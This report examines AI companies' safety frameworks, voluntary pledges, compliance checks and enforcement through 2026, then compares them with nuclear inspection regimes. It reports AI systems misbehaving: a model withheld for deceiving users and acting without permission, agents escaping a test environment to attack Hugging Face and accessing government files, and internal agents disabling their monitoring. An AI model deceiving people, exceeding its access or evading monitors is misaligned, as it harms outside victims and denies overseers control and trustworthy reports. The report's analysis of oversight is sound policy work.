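OpenAI first had to apply its Critical tier in August 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model is Critical for cyber if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems by itself, or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. On 6 August, OpenAI's staff concluded from several days of internal tests and expert assessments that they could not rule out these capabilities in Astra, a model still in development. The company announced the finding the next day in *Responding to the next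 frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

The framework's rules for development now mattered as much as its rules for release, because a model with these skills can do damage while engineers are still testing it. Without waiting to be sure, OpenAI paused Astra work that did not meet tougher security requirements. These included isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger encryption of the parameters, and monitoring for risky actions. It also said it would ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test Astra's cyber skills before release. On 18 August many Astra and cyber research tasks were still on hold, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

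According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company formally designated Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it as GPT-6 Astra two days later, four weeks after the first warning. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI restricted the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

Because of the framework, engineers stopped work and OpenAI withheld the most dangerous abilities from the public. But OpenAI ran the tests, chose the protections and decided that they were good enough. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also revising the framework at the time, because its models were approaching thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. That is a sensible reason, but outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had made Astra meet a set standard or changed the standard to suit Astra.

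In September, OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to Astra, because of how the model behaved. Capability thresholds had little to do with the decision. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, describes a process that pays more attention to such behaviour. A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before its release to outside customers. OpenAI also trains frontier models without live internet access.

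### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model's capabilities were far enough below the policy's thresholds or the required safeguards were in place.

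Anthropic had loosened some details before. In May 2025, about a week before it first applied its "ASL-3" security standard to a model, it decided that the standard did not have to protect against sophisticated insiders. It argued that someone who wanted help with a weapon was more likely to trick the model into answering than to have an employee steal it.

Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, removed the general pledge. Anthropic gave two main reasons:

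- The total risk depends on all developers. If a careful company stops while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company can no longer do research on the most advanced models or influence policy.
- Specific lists of required protections had proved too rigid for future models, whose dangers nobody can describe precisely in advance.

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in "unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead".

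Anthropic promised more openness in exchange. It now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public goals rather than "hard commitments". One goal was to develop an internal method that could find ways around its weapons filters as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. The deadline was January 2027, and the company finished in October 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Anthropic grades its own progress on these goals. An outside expert must review a Risk Report only if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. The Trust can request a review at other times.

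Critics objected more to the broken promise than to the new text. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* thanks Anthropic for announcing the change in advance, but argues that people had relied on the old commitments and that breaking them makes it harder for laboratories and governments to trust one another. A commenter in the forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that if Anthropic had always meant its promise to depend on other companies, it could have written that, and calls the move to a conditional policy "massive".

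The old pledge imposed a general duty to stop, but the 2025 edition already made an exception that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protections. The new policy has no general duty to stop.

Version 3.0 is some of the best evidence that competition weakens safety promises, because Anthropic itself names competition as the reason. It is weaker evidence that competition had made the promise impossible to keep, because Anthropic concedes that the situation it feared, pausing while careless rivals moved ahead, "has not yet arisen".

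Nine months later Anthropic did hold back a model on its own. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company wanted time to develop new protections, and that Amodei, its chief executive, might extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. The delay was meant to strengthen protections against hacking, for which version 3.4 sets no separate threshold. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's share price rose on the news. This does not fit the idea that investors always punish caution, though one day's trading proves little.

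### Promises made together

Companies that will not bind themselves alone might do so together. They first tried this on a large scale at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and China's Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below the thresholds it had set, which was close to the pledge that Anthropic later dropped. The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments but had no power to enforce them.

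Amodei made a more ambitious proposal on 12 September 2026 in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted companies to let outside evaluators work inside them, the industry to coordinate how fast it advances, and governments to cooperate worldwide. Anthropic unilaterally committed to the first step. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment, and that Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right". Musk's post did not commit xAI to anything. As reported, neither Anthropic's pledge nor OpenAI's had a deadline, and nobody outside the two companies can enforce them.

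Evaluators inside a company could watch training and internal use, which outside testers rarely see before release, but they would still depend on the company for access. Amodei does not expect voluntary action to be enough. In his November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed principles for legislation and listed Anthropic's voluntary steps. thezvi reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027.

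Only the White House Accord of 29 September 2026 has near-term deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump, who called it "morally binding". On 3 December the administration and the companies set the deadlines for auditors and internal controls mentioned earlier, along with some others. CNA (2026) lists them all:

- By 31 December 2026, each company should form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will introduce controls to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways.
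- By 31 January 2027, each company should have minimum standards for those controls in place. It "will aim to" have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

Checking whether a company's minimum standards are any good will be much harder than checking whether it has hired an auditor. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses one. The Accord has no legal force of its own. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer law, could perhaps act if a company deceived customers about its compliance, but the case would be about false advertising rather than unsafe models.

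The Dumfries House Principles, launched on 4 December 2026, are the least specific of these promises. They grew out of a meeting that King Charles III held in Scotland in September, and the signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Under the ten principles, AI must be "safe, honest and transparent by design" and humans must always remain in control, according to Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*. The principles have no published deadlines. IT-Online's *AI leaders get behind AI principles* (2026) notes that they are not meant to prescribe a regulatory system, and LaCasse says it is unclear whether they are binding. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 Astra, which was not always honest with users about what it had done, it would presumably have violated the honesty principle, but no regulator or court is responsible for deciding whether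 a company has violated the principles.

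## How compliance is checked, and how far companies have complied

Outsiders have five main ways to check whether an AI developer obeys the law and keeps its promises, and most depend on the developer's cooperation.

| Means of checking | What the checker sees | Who pays | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| System cards and other self-reports | Whatever the company publishes | The company | Tests the company did not run or report, and most internal use |
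| Testing by government institutes | The model itself, sometimes before release | Taxpayers | How the company trains the model and uses it internally |
| Private audits | The records, staff and systems that the contract opens up | Usually the audited company | Anything outside the contract, often including whether the rules are strict enough |
| Whistleblowers | Internal documents and events | Nobody, though the employee may pay with a career | Problems that staff have not noticed or dare not report |
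| Regulators' information requests | The documents the regulator asks for | Taxpayers, plus the company's cost of answering | Anything the regulator does not know to ask about |

The easiest way to check compliance is to read what a company publishes, which anyone can do. A reader can see that a promised document is missing or lacks detail, but can't tell whether the company ran a more demanding test and left out the result.

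Government institutes can measure a model's abilities for themselves, provided they can get hold of the model. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, needed months of talks before it could test Anthropic's Mythos, whose distribution abroad the American government had restricted, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* The European Commission is now building secure test sites of its own, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports. Its AI Office has about 125 staff. Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the AI Act, considers that nowhere near enough, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

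A private auditor can look further into a company than an institute usually does, because the contract can cover internal records and interviews with staff. But the company usually chooses and pays the auditor, who then has a reason not to upset it. Financial auditors face the same conflict, and regulators have long had rules on their independence. AI auditing has few such rules so far. The White House Accord's milestones, as CNA lists them, do not specify what the signatories' auditors must examine or publish. Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University proposes that evaluators disclose conflicts of interest and keep details that would help attackers confidential, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

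Whistleblowers can reveal things that auditors didn't think to look for. The AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for businesses that build on other companies' models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. An employee's warning is more useful to a regulator when it comes with documents. Many of the public warnings from AI company staff in 2026 were opinions about where the technology was heading, which may be well informed but do not prove that anyone broke a rule.

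### What the scorecards found

In 2023 leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, including commitments to test models for dangers and protect them from theft. Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into a scoring rubric and searched for public evidence that 16 companies had kept them. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the six members of an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, each scored at least 60 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model parameters, where 11 of the 16 scored zero.

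A score of zero means that the researchers found no public evidence of compliance. A company may have protected its models well without describing how, and security is where it has the best reason to withhold details. The scores therefore measure openness as much as conduct. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that what companies did "remains highly uncertain based on public information". They blame the design of the commitments, which were often too vague to show what counted as compliance. The White House also set up no mechanism to monitor the companies or report their actions to the public.

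The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI, grades companies on a broader set of practices. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, a panel of outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the institute's survey of the companies. Anthropic came first with a C+, ahead of OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. On a numerical scale where 4.0 is an A, they scored 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

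| Area | Indicators | Best grade | Companies graded F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | C+ | 4 of 9 |
| Current harms | 9 | B- | 2 of 9 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | B- | 2 of 9 |
| Existential safety | 4 | D+ | 6 of 9 |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | B | 4 of 9 |
| Information sharing | 10 | B+ | None |

The companies did best at sharing information and worst at existential safety, which concerns their plans for controlling much more capable systems. A company can raise its information-sharing grade by publishing more, but nobody yet knows how to write an existential safety plan that would deserve an A, so the low grades in that area partly reflect the limits of current science.

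Mistral, the leading European developer, came last in the panel's grades even though it signed the EU's Code of Practice. Strict law and a signature therefore do not guarantee good practice, although the Commission could not yet impose fines at the time.

Rankings also change quickly. The Future of Life Institute reports that Meta rose from sixth to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. *It’s ‘kind of jarring’* (Kulp, 2025) reports that both had received some of the worst grades possible seven months earlier. New documents or indicators may explain part of such a change. The scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs in use, eWeek notes.

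California's SB 53 makes a more direct check possible, because a company that publishes a safety framework must then follow it. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, compared OpenAI's framework with its model releases and alleged at least three violations, as Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promised to assign each new model a risk tier from one to three for each of four dangers:

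- cyber attacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control

The Midas Project found no such tiers for the preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53. It called its older Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach, and it did assess the models under that framework. This answer is reasonable for the dangers that both documents cover, but not for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework does not assess, as the Midas Project points out.

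Anyone can check whether the system cards include the tiers, but it is up to the attorney general and the courts to decide whether leaving them out breaks the law. At $1 million per violation, three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million.

### The incidents of 2026

Over about two and a half days in July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. About 700 agents allegedly took part, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI says it realised it had lost control of the agents only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI announced its role on 21 July, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face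 Hack* (2026).

It is unclear whether any AI law required OpenAI to report the attack. Nobody is known to have died or been injured, and nobody has claimed damage anywhere near $1 billion. Under SB 53, the attack would probably count as a "critical safety incident" only if the models had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, had done so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and had shown a materially greater risk of catastrophe by doing so. Lawyers could dispute every part of that definition. If the attack counted, OpenAI had to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The law keeps these reports out of public records, so the public can't check whether OpenAI filed one.

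The EU's Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. But four members of the European Parliament, including Benifei, argue that the AI Act does "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". If they are right, the Act doesn't cover the phase in which the 2026 incidents happened. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports similar doubts among legal experts, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same question. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied to the lawmakers that the Commission could enforce the Act from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affected the EU's internal market.

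In another case, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese confirmed this in September, and a government review later found that the agent had not accessed sensitive personal data, according to Biometric Update. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that the company's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, so about three months may have passed before the public heard of it. None of the American, European, Chinese or South Korean AI laws described earlier requires a developer to tell a foreign government that its model has entered a government system. OpenAI has said it notified the organisations affected by its incidents.

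Other developers had similar failures. Anthropic reported that models under evaluation had reached three outside organisations, and Google said in September that a Gemini model had accessed the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. Outsiders know about most of these cases because a company disclosed them or a victim noticed. Developers that monitor their agents closely will find more incidents than those that don't, so a count of disclosed incidents is a poor way to rank companies by safety.

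### The pauses

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work after these incidents. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model practises tasks and the developer's software rewards success. The two-week pause covered training meant to prepare models for release. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. On 31 August Anthropic said that it had halted cyber evaluations by outside partners and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

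On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run contacted an outside chatbot that it should not have been able to reach, and OpenAI had to stop again. The company ended the run and said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards.

No regulator ordered these pauses, so they are evidence that companies can slow down despite competition. But the companies chose what to stop and when to restart, and OpenAI's first pause did not prevent the September incident.

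In June the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after a report that someone had bypassed their safeguards. Biometric Update explains that Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. Anthropic complied fully, but it also cut off American users, whom the order did not cover.

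### Enforcement so far

The Commission used its new powers within a month of getting them. In late August, its AI Office sent two sets of information requests. One asked developers about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data or taken part in informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Companies can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself.

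In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said at a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), summarising a Euronews report, says the office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about their summer incidents because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. The Commission says several companies have complied with its requests, but won't name them or describe what they sent.

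The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed on 30 September that it had been investigating AI companies since the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. It is looking for unfair or deceptive practices and harm to consumers, and its investigations can lead to civil penalties, ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports. In October it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for marketing materials and documents on security incidents and safeguards, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The marketing materials could show whether either company advertised more careful testing than it carried out.

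State officials have been more confrontational. In August, 15 states demanded an explanation from OpenAI, the Pennsylvania Attorney General announced in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. That month, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

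On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, missed signs that agents had escaped in the weeks before the attack, and misled the public about its precautions. He also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These incidents are self-reported, and IBTimes UK cautions that they are not 80 confirmed cyber attacks.

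Bonta brought the case under California's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance rather than directly under SB 53. Those laws let him challenge the testing itself, whereas SB 53 mostly concerns what companies publish, report and promise. He is asking the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He is also asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant, so the total would depend on how the court counts violations.

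OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office. According to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot", while Bonta dismisses talk of rogue AI and blames "an internal culture" that put growth first. Ordinary care in testing would have prevented the attack if Bonta is right, whereas OpenAI's view implies that even careful developers could suffer similar failures. The incidents at Anthropic and Google give OpenAI's view some support, although several companies can also be careless in the same way.

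The case also shows the limits of information requests. Bonta alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. A company facing possible penalties has good legal reasons to disclose little, but regulators need those details to prevent further incidents. By early December no court had ruled on the allegations, and neither the Commission nor the FTC had announced a fine over the incidents.

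### When compliance does not lower the risk

Even perfect compliance may do little for safety if the required tests are weak. Suppose a model passes a test if evaluators run it 300 times and see no dangerous behaviour. A model that behaves dangerously in 1 per cent of runs would still pass about one time in twenty, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. If customers used that model a million times a day, it would behave dangerously in about 10,000 of those uses.

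This calculation assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. The *International AI Safety Report* warned that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. If a model misbehaves only when it does not detect a test, more test runs will not reveal the problem. Developers can instead monitor the model in use, but monitoring can also fail. In October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts, and a month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise, according to Associated Press.

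Tests can also cause harm. Evaluators often remove a model's safeguards to find out what it can do, and the attack on Hugging Face began in such a test environment. A law that requires more testing but not a secure place to do it could increase the risk.

Companies can also comply more easily by lowering their own standards. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the AI Safety Index found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. A study that checked only whether each company followed its current policy would miss this, and could even show better compliance after a company deleted a promise it was about to break. A fair comparison over time has to score each company against a fixed standard, or at least record what each policy used to require.

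A breach, however, does not necessarily make anyone less safe. Publishing a risk tier for loss of control with each release would not necessarily have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the attack came from experimental models that OpenAI had not released. The missing tiers would matter more if assigning them would have led OpenAI's staff to examine the test environment, but OpenAI has published nothing that settles whether it would have.

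## Nuclear weapons: what inspection and arms limits achieved

Outsiders who check on AI companies depend heavily on what those companies choose to reveal. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with governments, and states have been trying to solve it since 1946. Ten states have built nuclear weapons, and only South Africa has given up weapons it built itself.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to a new United Nations commission on atomic energy, proposed putting all the world's dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. The authority would own or manage the riskiest plants, license the rest and send inspectors into every country. No member of the Security Council would be able to veto the punishment of a country that broke the rules. The United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, would destroy its bombs once these controls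 were working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban nuclear weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, then work out the controls.

The order of inspection and disarmament mattered because it determined which side took the risk. If inspection came first, the Soviet Union would have to open its territory while the United States kept its bombs. If disarmament came first, the United States would give up its bombs before anyone could detect a secret Soviet programme. The Soviet Union did have such a programme, and it successfully tested a bomb in August 1949.

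The commission approved the American plan at the end of 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan needed Soviet consent in the Security Council and never got it. Historians still argue over whether either government expected the other to accept.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, allows the five states that had tested a bomb by the end of 1966 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) to keep their weapons. These states promise not to help others get nuclear weapons and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. Every other member promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspection of all its nuclear material. In return, members get access to civilian nuclear technology.

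So inspection came first for the states without weapons, while the armed states made a promise with no deadline. Many of the unarmed states have resented this ever since. They also worried that inspection would put their nuclear industries at a disadvantage. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reports that the armed states eased this fear by offering to open their own commercial plants to inspectors. (Baker did most of this research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team.)

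India, Israel and Pakistan have nuclear weapons and never joined the treaty. Inspectors visit all three countries but check only particular items and facilities, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

### How inspection works

Nuclear safeguards are the accounting and inspection by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. For a typical NPT member without weapons, the process runs as follows:

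1. The state declares every facility that holds nuclear material, apart from uranium mines, mills and some waste sites.
2. The operators keep accounts of how much material enters, leaves and remains in each part of a plant.
3. Inspectors put seals on containers and install cameras, so that anyone who opens or moves the material between visits is likely to leave a trace.
4. Inspectors visit, sometimes at random and with as little as 24 hours' notice. They count items, measure radiation, take samples and compare the results with the accounts.
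5. If the figures don't match, the agency asks for an explanation, repeats the measurements or requests special access. The agency's 35-nation Board of Governors can then report the state to the UN Security Council and General Assembly.

Inspectors can precisely measure just a sample of containers. Suppose an operator has taken a little material from 20 of a plant's 100 containers. An inspector who carefully checks ten at random has about a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 20. If the operator has instead emptied a single container, a sample of ten would include it only one time in ten, so inspectors also make quick, rough measurements of many containers. Baker gives the agency's target as a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion of the most sensitive material.

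The agency can report a state to the Security Council if it cannot verify that the state's nuclear material is still in peaceful use, even without proof of a weapons programme. In practice, the Board tends to wait for clearer evidence. Once a state is reported, the Security Council decides on any penalty, and each of its five permanent members has a veto.

Nuclear verification is fairly cheap. The IAEA had about $150 million for it in 2022. In 2025, its inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field at over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*.

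### Why the alarm has to come early

The agency plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. It also estimates the "conversion time", how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon. The IAEA safeguards glossary of 2022 gives these figures:

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
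|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days |
| The same, as oxide or another pure compound | Same | 1 to 3 weeks |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | Same | 1 to 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months |

Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains less than 1 per cent of it, and enrichment raises that share. Uranium is classed as highly enriched when the share reaches 20 per cent.

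The time it takes to detect a diversion should roughly match the conversion time, according to IAEA guidance quoted in the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. If an inspector takes six months to prove that metal is missing, the state has probably already made a bomb. Even a suspicion in the first week gives other governments a response window, the time in which they can still act to restore their position. The IAEA also expects the risk of early detection to deter states from attempting a diversion. But if false alarms were frequent, governments would stop taking alarms seriously.

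The agency doesn't fully meet its own standard. Baker reports that it typically inspects every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material. If a state took highly enriched metal the day after a monthly visit, it could finish the bomb parts about three weeks before the inspectors returned. The conversion times assume that the state has already built and tested everything else it needs, so most states would take longer. But critics say that a skilled designer could make a bomb with an eighth to half of a significant quantity.

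### Iraq, South Africa and North Korea

Iraq belonged to the NPT and let inspectors into its declared plants. It also ran a secret weapons programme, some of it in buildings next to the ones the inspectors visited. Other countries learned how close Iraq had come to a bomb only after they defeated it in the 1991 Gulf War.

The inspectors had followed their own rules, but the agreements they worked under concentrated on material that states had declared. Baker lists several expert explanations for this gap, including that negotiators expected intelligence agencies to report secret plants, thought most states could not build a complete fuel industry, and knew that governments would refuse inspectors who could go anywhere. Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret facilities that these inspections missed.

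The IAEA responded in 1993 with a reform programme that led to the Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that adopts this agreement must declare more, including its mines and its production of equipment such as centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Inspectors can also ask to take samples almost anywhere in the country, though the state may offer an alternative if it cannot provide access. These samples can reveal tiny particles of processed uranium long after the processing has stopped.

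The protocol helps inspectors investigate a suspicious site, but finding one in a whole country is still hard. Baker concludes that inspectors depend on tips from national intelligence agencies. More than half of the NPT members without nuclear weapons have adopted the protocol. Baker knows of no member that built a secret plant to make bomb material while the protocol applied, but also calls the protocol nearly untested, because Iran is the only country known to have pursued weapons under it.

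South Africa dismantled six finished bombs before it joined the NPT in 1991, but did not admit to having had them until 1993. The IAEA then had to reconstruct years of past production to check that no material remained hidden. The government cooperated, and inspectors learned what they would need to verify that a country had no secret facilities. Inspectors had no part in South Africa's decision to disarm, but the case is good evidence that they can confirm disarmament when a government wants it.

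In North Korea, by contrast, inspectors detected a violation but other countries failed to stop the weapons programme. The IAEA began inspections in 1992 and soon found that the country had produced more plutonium than it had declared. In a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel and other help. The deal collapsed, North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003, and it tested a bomb in 2006. Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that the treaty allows a member to leave, but the United Nations does not recognise this withdrawal as legitimate. Other countries had more than a decade's warning from the inspectors, but they could not agree on an effective response or were unwilling to make the sacrifices it required.

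### Iran and the loss of access

Iran accepted much stricter limits in a 2015 deal with the United States and five other powers. It agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, apply the Additional Protocol and buy nuclear equipment only through a monitored channel. The United States left the deal in 2018. Iran then expanded its enrichment and stopped applying the protocol in 2021, but inspectors continued to visit its plants almost daily.

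On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance because Iran had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel started bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined soon afterwards. Iran's parliament then passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency. A second war began in February 2026.

The IAEA estimated that just before the 2025 attacks Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. That stockpile contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, a little over ten significant quantities. Inspectors no longer know where it all is. *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (The Business Times) quotes a November 2026 report in which the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, wrote that it was "not able to conclude" that Iran had not diverted material from peaceful use. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium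 stockpile* (Weiss, 2026) reports that the agency has also never seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared one day before inspectors were due there.

According to the IAEA's table, material in this form can be made into weapon parts within weeks, and by November no inspector had checked it for 17 months. That doesn't mean Iran has a bomb. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged its three known working enrichment plants, and Grossi said in October that he saw no sign of Iran rebuilding its damaged facilities, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*. But inspectors cannot rule out work at a site they don't know about.

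The Board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council three times, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). It reported Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026) describes the referral as largely symbolic because Russia and China, which voted against it, can veto any sanctions.

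Iran blames its non-compliance on the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026), and told the IAEA in November that it could not discuss monitoring while under military threat. The first claim is weak, because the Board's finding came before the attacks and concerned much older activities. The second is harder to dismiss, because a government that expects an attack has reason to fear that inspectors will help its enemies find targets, intentionally or not.

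By mid-November Iran was allowing inspections only at its Bushehr power station, where the last one had taken place in September. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed* that on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

### Limits between rivals

The United States and the Soviet Union began limiting their arsenals in 1972 without inspectors. The Soviet government feared espionage and refused to admit them, so each side counted the other's missile launchers by satellite. This was possible because missile silos are large and hard to hide.

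The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went further, requiring the United States and the Soviet Union to disarm and inspect each other at the same time, four decades after the Baruch Plan. It banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them while inspectors from the other side watched. Each country also stationed inspectors outside the gates of a missile plant in the other to check what came out.

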